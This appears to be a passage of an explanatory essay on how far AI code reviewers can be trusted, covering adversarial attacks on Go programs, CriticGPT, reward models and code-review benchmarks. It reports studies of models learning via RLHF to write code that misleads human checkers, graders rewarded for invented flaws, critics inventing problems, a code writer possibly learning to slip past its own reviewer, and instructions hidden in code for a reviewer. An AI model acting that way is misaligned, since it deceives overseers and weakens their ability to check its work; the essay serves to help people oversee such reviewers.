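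It is reasonable to call this machine intuition, although Ruoss and colleagues point out that a network may learn to carry out something like a step-by-step search across its layers. Even so, the network produces only a number for each move, with no line of play that a person could check.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2299, nearly 600 points lower than against people. The researchers suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also sometimes lost a winning position by switching from one winning plan to another. It could not distinguish a forced win in three moves from one in five, because both fall in the top bin, and it had no memory of which plan it had been following. The researchers dealt with this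 by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network's five best options all appeared to be almost certain wins.

### Positions unlike the training data

All this testing used ordinary chess. A model's record on familiar material may not hold for material outside the range of its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. To test this, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to reproduce Stockfish's preferred move. They first removed from the training data every position with more pieces of one type than a game starts with, or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. Such positions, which made up 0.43% of the data, arise only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. The researchers then tested the network on the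 missing kinds of position and on some much stranger ones.

| Type of position | Moves that were legal | Moves that matched Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97% | 30% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 98% | 31% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96% | 23% |
| Up to four rooks and 15 knights | 90% | 2% |

On boards that no real game would produce, the network still nearly always made legal moves, but its moves agreed with Stockfish much less often. Someone who checked only for legality would barely have noticed the drop in agreement. An AI reviewer's flag could likewise name a real function and describe a possible kind of bug but still be wrong, because a reviewer that has lost its judgment can still write in the form of a good report.

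The table probably exaggerates the fall in quality. Several opening moves are about equally good, so a network can disagree with Stockfish's first choice and still play well. On the shuffled starting positions, 89% of its moves were among Stockfish's top ten. A player with 15 knights may also have many ways to win. The network matched Stockfish 68% of the time on puzzles with the missing kinds of position, compared with 71% on ordinary puzzles. Usually only one move in these puzzles is good. Unfamiliar material did not always cause failure, so it is hard to predict from a position's appearance how far the network's accuracy will drop.

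Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on whole games of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces at the start. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. But on Lichess, where it played both people and programs, its rating was about the same in both games. The researchers suggest that Stockfish searches in the same way whatever the starting position, while people rely heavily on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so they also lose some of their skill in Chess960. Comparing an AI reviewer with human reviewers could hide a similar decline in the AI if the humans find the material equally unfamiliar.

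### The ring that Go programs misjudged

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Go programs overtook the best humans in 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting well above human strength, but it lost to amateurs.

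The attacker won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the attacker's stones, and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the capture.

Giving KataGo more time to search helped, but it still lost 72% of games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. KataGo's search uses the same network to suggest moves and to evaluate the resulting positions, so an error in the network also affects the search that is supposed to catch it. An AI reviewer that rereads its own flag and finds it convincing may have the same problem.

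People could use the trick too. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method from records of the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

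KataGo's developer, David Wu, has proposed an explanation. To judge whether a group is in danger, a player has to count the empty points around it. Wu thinks the network learned to do this locally, with each point passing a running total to its neighbours along the group. This works if the group has ends, but if the group forms a ring, the total can travel round and include the same points again, so the group appears safer than it is. A comment on *Natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard*, an online post about the attack, compares this to a common programming mistake, in which code that doesn't record where it has been works on branching structures but fails on loops.

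Wu found that the misjudgment disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the group inside was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared two boards that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring on only one of them, and found that a few of the network's internal signals changed sharply. Wu also estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. A faulty way of counting would therefore have done KataGo almost no harm during training.

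Part of this explanation depends on KataGo's design, which passes information across the board from neighbour to neighbour. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a strong Go program that instead uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A ring attack still beat it in 78% of games. The researchers suspect that the training is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself gains little from exploring positions that neither side has learned to exploit.

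### How far retraining helped

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained such rings. By May 2023, the retrained program had beaten the original attacker in all 50 games of one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring. KataGo's May 2024 version had more than twice as much training on ring positions, but Tseng and colleagues found an attacker that beat it in 56% of games, even when KataGo used a large amount of search.

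Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The final defender beat the earlier attackers nearly every time, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at a high search setting. A newly trained attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at a lower setting but only 4% when the defender searched more. Retraining made the program harder to beat and increased the computing power needed to beat it, but the program did not learn what a ring is, since each new variant of the attack could fool it again. A human who understood the trick would have found all the variants about equally easy to handle.

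These programs date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may have overcome the weakness. A similar gap could remain in an AI reviewer after its developers train it on examples of a bug it has missed. Testing it again on those examples would show only that it had learned them, so an overseer would also need to test it on new variants of the bug.

### What carries over to code review

Go meets the two conditions about as well as chess does, and KataGo had far more practice than any human. But it had almost no practice with large rings of stones, so its expertise was fractionated even within Go. The relevant cue was visible on the board, and amateurs could learn to use it.

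A reviewer's accuracy on typical material is a poor guide to its accuracy on cases like these. Suppose a reviewer always misjudges one kind of code change, which makes up one change in 1,000, and judges every other change correctly. Its overall accuracy is 99.9%, and a random sample of 100 changes has about a 90% chance of including none of the kind it misjudges. An overseer would learn more by also checking a separate sample of unusual work, such as code in a rare language or for uncommon hardware. This matters more when someone is trying to get a flaw past the reviewer, because an attacker can make a rare situation common, as the Go attackers did.

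The reviewer's own confidence may not reveal the problem, as KataGo's 99% estimates show. Agreement among several AI reviewers may not reveal it either. Ring attacks have also beaten other leading Go programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt, probably because the programs had similar training.

Code differs from board games in ways that mostly make the overseer's job harder. A Go position has a definite value under fixed rules, and playing on soon exposes a bad judgment. Whether a piece of code is wrong can depend on what its author intended, on other files or on how people use the program, and a bug may go unnoticed for years. No equivalent of Stockfish can label 15 billion code changes as sound or flawed. An overseer can also easily see that a board with three white queens is unusual, but may not be able to tell which code is unlike the model's training data without knowing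 what that data contained.

Code is in one respect easier to check than a Go position, because an AI reviewer can often get independent evidence by writing a test and running the program, whereas KataGo could only examine more moves with the same faulty network.

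## CriticGPT and later AI critics trained to find bugs

Code has no equivalent of the chess engine Stockfish to label it, but in 2024 OpenAI created a small set of labelled code by paying people to insert bugs, which those people then knew for certain were there. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues used these bugs to train CriticGPT in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and a model's answer and writes a critique of the answer.

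OpenAI wanted the critic for its own training process. ChatGPT learned partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with higher predicted scores. The method goes wrong when people overlook errors, which a good critic could point out.

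### Bugs that somebody put there

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had found it in code review. They also had access to a critic model, and OpenAI asked them to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This steered them towards bugs that were hard for the current critic to detect.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own descriptions. The contractor rated each critique on whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then trained the critic to get high scores from it.

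One published critique concerns a function that should open files only inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", which is also true of files in a folder called /safedir-old. CriticGPT pointed this out, and a programmer could confirm it in a minute. The critique also listed harmless details as problems, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated them.

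Feedback on unaltered code was much poorer. Contractors often disagreed about which critique of an unaltered, low-rated answer was better, and they agreed far more when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 scored that comparison.

An inserted bug therefore provides the quick, certain feedback that reviewers normally lack, but only on whether the critique found that bug. Feedback on whether the critique's other comments are true still depends on what the rater can work out. This kind of training should therefore improve recall more reliably than precision.

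### CriticGPT against human reviewers

The human critics came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time, and the models caught many more of the bugs. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and an earlier rater had caught, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of cases.

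McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews and partly to their unfamiliarity with particular programming libraries. They are confident that some people could have outperformed the models of the time.

CriticGPT invented problems and raised nitpicks much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted comments and less often added any. Their critiques covered more of the serious problems than critiques people wrote alone, and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so the contractors helped mostly by removing comments.

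### Trading invented problems for real ones

Critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, because a longer list is more likely to include both. OpenAI's researchers controlled this trade-off with a search procedure. It forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage of the code and generates four versions of what follows. It keeps the two versions that the reward model scores highest, makes each quote another passage, and generates four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 28 critiques (4 + 8 + 8 + 8), and the search picks the one with the highest value of

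*R* + *λh*,

where *R* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of quoted passages and *λ* is a number that the researchers choose.

Suppose *R* is 1.0 for a critique with two comments and 0.4 for one with five. The three extra comments lower *R* by 0.6, or 0.2 each, so the search picks the longer critique if *λ* is above 0.2. With a higher *λ*, the search finds more bugs but also reports more false ones, and changing *λ* requires no retraining. The researchers did not know which setting would help raters most. The search also cannot check whether a comment is correct, because *R* only predicts how much a rater would like the critique.

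The same trade-off appears when a reviewer rereads the code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested an AI reviewer on small Python programs that passed their visible tests, though some failed tests hidden from the reviewer. One reading blocked 10.7% of the faulty programs. Blocking a program whenever the reviewer objected in any of eight readings raised this to 30.0%, but also blocked 16.0% of the correct programs. Such a block is weak evidence of a flaw, because it multiplies the odds of one by only about 1.9 (30/16).

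### From inserted bugs to natural ones

CriticGPT seems to have learned the habits of the people who inserted the bugs. The version without the search did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The test on natural bugs also didn't measure how well CriticGPT finds bugs that people miss, because a person had already noticed every bug in that set.

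OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic claimed a problem, reviewers who saw its critique found a substantial one in 24% of cases. Second raters working without critiques marked down only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The 24% is a rough estimate of how often the critic's flags point to serious problems in work that looks fine. It may be too high, since a persuasive critique can lower a rating by itself.

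An early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors on a harder test. They saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running either. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce any correct solutions to such problems, and the researchers suspect that a single quick critique was not enough to deal with bugs in problems this hard.

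*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) later compared inserted bugs with real ones more directly, by giving 12 models hardware designs to review. Of these designs, 42 had one version with a small automatic change, such as a swapped operator, and another with a real mistake by a code-writing model. In total, the reviewers missed 9 of 504 inserted bugs and 28 of 504 real ones. Mahmud's explanation is that a swapped operator is a single visible change, while a model's own mistake sits in code generated to look right. OpenAI's contractors worked harder to hide the bugs they inserted, so CriticGPT's training may have suffered less from inserted bugs being easier to find.

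The drop was far larger in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of five models, where a score combining precision and recall fell from 0.847 on mostly synthetic bugs to 0.066 on real ones. The synthetic bugs were small and familiar, and each sample contained one. The models found almost none of the real performance problems, because whether a database query is too slow depends on how much data it handles, which the text of the change doesn't show.

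Inserted bugs are therefore good for training a reviewer, but they give a poor estimate of how many natural bugs it will catch. Natural bugs also need careful labels. Most of Mahmud's reviewers at first seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code-writing model, but all of these apparent misses came from three correct designs that had failed their tests because of simulator quirks.

### When a critique only has to sound right

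Another of OpenAI's published critiques deals with a short encryption program. According to one comment, the program imports a library under a name that an older, insecure library also uses. According to another, it discards a tag needed to detect tampering. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the critique's comments is invented, and a rater who doesn't know the library would struggle to tell which. If raters reward invented comments because they sound expert, the critic learns to write more of them.

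Nobody seems to have measured how far this happened to CriticGPT, but an experiment with a model that writes programs shows how it can happen. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people checking programs usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they trained a small model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem. People then approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more correct, and approved wrong programs 18.3 points more often. The model had learned to write code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. A critic trained on approval could similarly learn to make claims that are hard to check.

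A reward for the right verdict has a similar weakness. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to grade mathematical proofs. The model could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score, even if it invented the flaws it listed. The developers added a second model to check whether the listed flaws existed.

Mahmud checked whether correct "buggy" verdicts in hardware review named the real defect, and found that 94% did. Most of the exceptions came from models that rejected a lot of code. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty designs buggy but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. A reviewer that flags nearly everything will have high recall even if it recognises few of the defects, so overseers should check its reasons as well as count its correct flags.

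Jin and Chen (2026) report in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that asking a model to explain its decision and propose fixes can make it reject more correct code. The order of verdict and reason seems to matter. Mahmud's reviewers normally gave the verdict before the reason, and in 15 cases the two contradicted each other. Putting the reason first, with an instruction to trace the code step by step, raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 11 to 16 points, mostly by reducing false rejections. The same instruction did not improve accuracy when the verdict still came first, so reasoning written after a flag is probably often a defence of it.

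### The reviewer that OpenAI deployed

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code and could not run them. OpenAI's later reviewer, part of its Codex coding system, can search the whole codebase and run the code. Trębacz, who designed CriticGPT's search procedure, and colleagues report that these abilities let the later reviewer catch more critical problems while raising fewer false alarms. By October 2025, it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI.

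The team chose precision over recall because people would be at risk of bypassing a noisy tool, and also because many possible "issues" in a change are misreadings of what its author intended. A deployed reviewer often has to guess the author's intentions. An automated check used while training a code-writing model has extra information about the task, and it is also acceptable for that check to be over-sensitive. Users can still ask the deployed reviewer for everything it suspects, and they get more real bugs along with more false ones.

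The reviewer's precision was hard to measure. OpenAI hired experienced software engineers to judge its comments, but they found this difficult with code they didn't maintain. In a talk about her and her colleagues' work, Trębacz recalled several comments on her own code that seemed wrong until an hour of digging showed that the reviewer was right. A quick dismissal is therefore weak evidence that a flag was false.

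### When the writer reviews its own code

OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer use the same underlying model. This arrangement is common. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues for ending compulsory human review of routine changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and studies have found that their comments concern style and small improvements more than deep errors. An agent can read the full file, its history and its tests, and can also run the tests. Monperrus expects that as AI systems write more code, tired humans will approve whatever looks right. He would reserve their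 attention for high-risk changes.

Monperrus also lists objections. An attacker can hide instructions to the reviewer in the code, and when a change does harm, a named person is legally expected to answer for it. A reviewer may also miss the mistakes that its model family tends to make. Monperrus's main safeguard against missed bugs is to require several independent agents to agree, and how well this works depends largely on how independent they are.

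Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share *m* of the bugs, and that *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of bugs, together they miss 4% if their errors are independent and 20% if their blind spots are identical. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of two models judging the same claims. At that correlation, the two reviewers would together miss 8% of the bugs.

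*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that models make more similar errors if they come from the same developer, and also if they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less than asking a different model. When Mahmud drew five verdicts from each of three models, each model's five verdicts all agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs, and a majority vote did not raise accuracy.

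Self-review can still be worthwhile. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two coding models review their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final program.

| Writer | No review | Codex GPT-5.5 reviews | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 84.5% | 89.7% |
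| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 82.8% | 91.4% |

Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 failed solutions and broke 6 that worked, so most of its errors were slips that a second reading could catch. But when it reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired 3 and broke 13. Using a different model as the reviewer did not help when that model was weaker and its mistaken objections were applied directly to the code.

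When two AI reviewers are similarly strong, using different models may help catch more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of them, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Reviewers from other developers also raised false alarms of their own, often by claiming that features or tools of the model that wrote the material did not exist.

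Dong's results show how easily such comparisons mislead, because much of what looked like a blind spot was a higher threshold for blocking. A reviewer from the same company as the writer blocked a smaller share of faulty programs than one from another company, by 26.4 percentage points. But it also blocked only 3.3% of correct programs, against 16.0%. When Dong counted every comment instead of only those marked as blocking, the same-company reviewer had flagged more of the faulty programs, 59.1% against 34.5%.

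The conversation in which a model reviews its work also matters. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate code they had just written, either in the same conversation or in a new one. In a new conversation, a working piece of code outscored a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in a single response, mainly because it rated faulty code too generously. Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. CriticGPT's contractors similarly tended to overrate their own critiques. Starting a new conversation is an easy precaution, although Song found no significant benefit from it.

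OpenAI has looked for signs that using the same model to write and review code weakens review. Authors act on 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, but these figures can't reveal shared blind spots, which produce no comments. In the team's more informative test on known bugs, the reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in code written by Codex. The researchers also worry that the model could learn to write code that gets past its own review, which they acknowledge they can't measure directly.

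A reviewer from another company won't solve every problem of this kind. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that, without an outside statement of what the code should do, a reviewer can only check the code against itself. Dong examined 57 faulty programs that reviewers from three model families had all passed. Two AI raters judged that, for 44 of them, the written specification did not settle what the program should do in the failing case.

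## A benchmark of 1,800 known bugs

When developers fix a bug in a large software project, the project's records usually show what was wrong and which lines the repair changed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used such records to build CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 code changes that each contained a real, unplanted bug that people noticed and fixed. The team, mostly from Microsoft, wanted to know whether a company could let AI both write and review its code with little or no supervision, like a factory that runs with the lights off because nobody works there.

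### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

In half of the 1,000 public tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the project merged the change (accepted it into the main code). Yang and colleagues collected 1.4 million review discussions from popular open-source projects, removed those that bots had started or authors had rejected, and drew a sample of 8,639. A language model then discarded discussions that weren't about bugs, such as those about style or naming, leaving 865.

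The bugs in the other half got past review and were reported later. To trace each one, the team ran git blame, a command that shows which earlier change last touched each line, on the lines that the repair had altered. The change responsible for the largest share of those lines probably introduced the bug. This method, known as SZZ, can identify the wrong change, because the last person to touch a faulty line may only have tidied it. A language model therefore checked 1,168 pairs of a repair and a suspected change and kept 736. A final screening for vague reports left 689.

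The team kept 500 tasks of each kind, from 98 projects. They examined 40 of the collected bugs by hand and judged that 37 were concrete defects a reviewer could have detected. If the rest are similar, about one task in 13 is unfair, and even a perfect reviewer would score somewhat below 100%. The remaining 800 tasks come from two private code collections at one large company. The collections average more than 100,000 source files each, compared with about 3,000 for the public projects.

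For each task, an agent receives the project as it stood before the change, without any later history that would reveal the repair. It also gets the change and the author's title and description, but no hint that there is a bug. It writes a list of findings, most severe first. Three language models from different companies then vote on whether each finding matches the known bug. On a sample of 40, their votes agreed closely with the researchers' labels. The main score is the share of tasks in which one of the first five findings matches.

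### How much the best agent caught

The best agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and caught 71.9% of the public bugs within its first five findings. Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older, caught 47.7%. Newer models have come out since, so the best score today is probably higher.

| Findings counted (Claude Opus 5) | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people caught after merging |
|---|---|---|
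| First only | 48.3% | 36.2% |
| First three | 71.2% | 55.4% |
| First five | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| First ten | 86.0% | 68.6% |

The agent also had more trouble with bugs that human reviewers had missed, which suggests that people and models share some blind spots. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because git blame is less reliable for locating where a bug began than a comment someone wrote on the change at the time.

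Across all the models tested, 89% of the correct findings were among the first three in the list. That figure makes the ranking look better than it is, because most models wrote only two or three findings per review. Opus 5 wrote about six, and 82% of the bugs in its first ten findings were in the first three, compared with roughly half if the order were random. An overseer who reads only the first three findings will therefore see most of the bugs the agent caught. But agents rank findings by severity, so a high position doesn't necessarily mean a finding is likely to be right.

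The standard instructions are to report only important findings. When Yang and colleagues asked for a comprehensive list, recall within the first five findings rose by about five percentage points for three other models but did not rise for Opus 5. Those three models had probably detected some bugs and left them out under the standard instructions. Pooling several reviews helped less. Pooling three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, raised recall from 57.3% to 60.8% at more than three times the cost. Pooling three reviews from different models gave 59.8%.

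### Where the cues are

Yang and colleagues estimated which bugs the agents tended to catch using a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the other measured factors constant. They expressed each effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a catch in one situation divided by the odds in another. The odds of a catch are the chance of catching the bug divided by the chance of missing it, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3. The last column below applies each ratio to a bug that the agent would otherwise have a 50% chance of catching.

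| Factor | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bug visible in the change itself | 2.62 | 72% |
| Severe bug | 1.91 | 66% |
| Larger change (by one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale) | 0.59 | 37% |
| Change that fixes another bug, compared with one that adds a feature | 0.52 | 34% |
| Usability bug, compared with one that makes the program do the wrong thing | 0.45 | 31% |

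A reader can recognise a visible bug from the changed lines alone, without checking other files, knowing the project or running the program. Kahneman and Klein's first condition, that reliable cues exist, holds best for these bugs. For the others, the agent has to find the cue, which sometimes isn't in the code at all. A larger change contains the same cue among more distractions. The result for bug fixes is more surprising, and the researchers suggest that agents concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it might break.

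The table shows only roughly where cues are valid. Agents may catch severe bugs more often simply because they are trained and instructed to concentrate on serious problems. A language model also assigned the visibility labels, and it agreed with human labels less closely on visibility than on the type of change. If that model tended to label bugs visible when they were easy for a language model to spot, the ratio of 2.62 is too high.

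The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on the company's private code, partly because only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the change, against 46.1% of the public ones. But this difference accounts for only 20% of the gap. Much of the rest may come from the models' lack of knowledge about the company's own systems, which they could not have learned in training. Models may also have seen some of the public bugs and their repairs during training, and the comparison can't separate that advantage from real skill. Project size alone is a less likely cause because it made no measurable difference among the public tasks, although the company's codebases are far larger than the average public project.

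These ratios are about missed bugs, so they mainly help an overseer judge how much to trust a review that flags nothing. Such a review gives some reassurance about a short change that adds a feature, but much less about a long bug fix in private code. An overseer who stopped looking for bugs in the long fix would be showing automation bias. Weak cues should also make the reviewer's flags less reliable, but CRBugBench can't test that.

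### Reading the code without running it

The agents spent about 75% of their steps reading and searching files and only 8% running code, so most of their findings came from reading, without an independent check. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often, in 9.7% of its steps, which exposed a few bugs that other models missed. When reviewing a change to a video downloader, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code and reported that the code had extracted an identifier from only two of the nine livestream pages it tried. In another task, it installed development tools and built a small test to prove that a required file was missing from the finished program.

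The six strongest models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and reported something about that file in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. In about a quarter of runs, then, an agent flagged the right file for a reason other than the bug. An overseer who checked only whether a flagged file contained a bug would count those runs as successes.

The models missed some bugs because they treated the author's claims or code as correct. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the code didn't match the intended behavior given in the change's description and a code comment, yet every model approved the faulty condition. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and spent its effort checking other parts of the file against it.

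An author's description is normally a good cue, because most code does roughly what its author intended. But buggy code often differs from what its author intended, so the description can mislead on the changes a reviewer is supposed to catch. Somebody trying to get a flaw past the reviewer could also write a false description. An overseer could ask for one review with the description and one without it. The second could not replace the first, because a reviewer needs to know the author's intentions to recognise some bugs.

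### Human and agent together

Yang and colleagues report that humans alone caught 50% of the public bugs, the best agent caught 71.9%, and the two together caught 82.1%. The team built the benchmark so that human reviewers had caught the bugs in half the tasks and missed them in the rest. The human score therefore had to be 50% however good the reviewers were, and comparing it with the agent's score can't show that the agent is better than a human reviewer.

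The combined figure is the average of 100% for the first half and the agent's 64.2% for the second. The 64.2% is the informative part because it covers bugs that had got past a project's normal review. The comparison also omits bugs that neither reviewers nor users ever noticed.

A human and an agent would together reach 82.1% only if seeing the agent's list did not make the human's own review worse and the human recognised every correct finding on the list. A controlled study of expert developers, discussed later, casts doubt on the first assumption.

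The researchers also found that humans did relatively well on maintainability problems and relatively badly on severe bugs. The result for severe bugs may come from how the researchers collected the bugs. A bug that escaped review entered the benchmark only if somebody later wrote a detailed report about it, and people are more likely to write one when a bug is severe.

### How many flags are right

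CRBugBench measures recall but not false alarms. Every task contains a bug, so the agents never review a sound change, and nobody checks the findings that don't match the known bug. Opus 5's other findings, about five per review, could be real bugs, trivial complaints or invented problems. A reviewer that raised more false alarms would not score lower as long as it ranked them below the known bug.

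In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did measure precision, using 174 known bugs from Python projects that they traced back in a similar way. Precision was between 3.2% and 5.1%, but these figures may understate how useful the reviewers are. Each change has only one labelled bug, and a comment counts as right only if it matches that bug, so a comment about a different, equally real bug lowers the score.

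OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored highest, catching 32.8% of the bugs with roughly six comments per change. Even if it had caught all 174 bugs with the same number of comments, its precision would have been only about 16%. A language model acting as judge rated 66% of the same comments as useful. The share of correct comments is therefore probably well above 5.1%, but the benchmark isn't enough to determine how far above, because comments rated useful may include remarks about style.

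The 66% came from an agent that had to reread its own review and look for bugs it had missed. In a single pass, the same model caught fewer of the known bugs (27.0%), but the judge rated 84% of its comments as useful. The smaller GPT-5 mini showed the same trade-off, with the share of useful comments falling from 74% in a single pass to 48% with rereading.

That trade-off did not hold up when *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with new reviews. Rereading raised both recall and usefulness for every model. The paper also dropped precision as a measure and showed that usefulness scores are unstable. One fixed set of comments by GPT-5.2 was rated 99% useful or 15% useful, depending on which model judged it and with what instructions. The 99% came from telling the judge to call a comment noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. Human judgments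 also varied. When three expert developers sorted 60 comments into known bugs, other valid suggestions and noise, any two of them agreed on only 48% to 75% of the comments.

Acceptance by developers, the usual substitute for precision, is another possible measure. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found in *CodeReviewBench* that developers acted on 66% to 76% of the suggestions from the five most precise tools, counting only changes where somebody responded after the review. Two of the researchers work for companies whose tools the benchmark ranks. Experts judged that 60.7% of a separate sample of comments identified real issues, so acceptance may be a fair proxy for precision. Live records, such as those for the Linux kernel discussed in the next section, are a better test.

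### False alarms that were not false

Researchers can measure false alarms more directly by giving reviewers programs known to be correct. Farrag (2026) did this in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, which repeated Jin and Chen's experiment on whether asking for explanations and fixes makes models reject more correct code. Six current models from different companies reviewed short Python and Java programs. They rejected 10.6% of the supposedly correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

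Many of these rejections were correct. Farrag tested the disputed programs on new inputs and found defects in 79 that had passed an earlier check of the labels. With corrected labels, the two rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. The original study's labels were even less reliable, because part of its checking code defined tests but never ran them.

The models missed about 1% of the faulty programs. If 10 in 100 programs are faulty, the corrected rates imply that about 65% of rejections with an explanation are right. If only 1 in 100 is faulty, that figure falls to about 15%. The programs in the benchmark are short and have written requirements, so these rates probably don't apply to a large change in an old project.

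### Scientific code, results and data

Dong, whose tests on small Python programs appeared in the previous section, also tried an OpenAI model as a reviewer of three kinds of scientific work. Dong fixed the plans and hypotheses for each study in advance and used checks that don't depend on a model's opinion. As before, any objection serious enough to block the work counted as a flag, even if it appeared in only one reading.

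The code study used steps from research problems in 16 scientific fields, with numerical tests written by scientists. An Anthropic model wrote the programs, and the tests classified 81 as faulty and 150 as correct. The reviewer saw the problem description and the code but not the tests.

For the study of results, Dong took 74 correct programs and packaged each with its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a short report. Dong then made a second copy of each package with a false number in it. In 49 of these copies, the false number disagreed with another file or with the log. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same false number into every file, as somebody fabricating a result might.

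The data study used 280 small tables about concrete, aircraft wing noise, power plants and superconductors. Half had an inserted fault, such as mixed units, swapped columns or duplicated rows.

The last column of this table divides the share of faulty items flagged by the share of sound items flagged.

| Material | Readings | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | A flag multiplies the odds by |
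|---|---|---|---|---|
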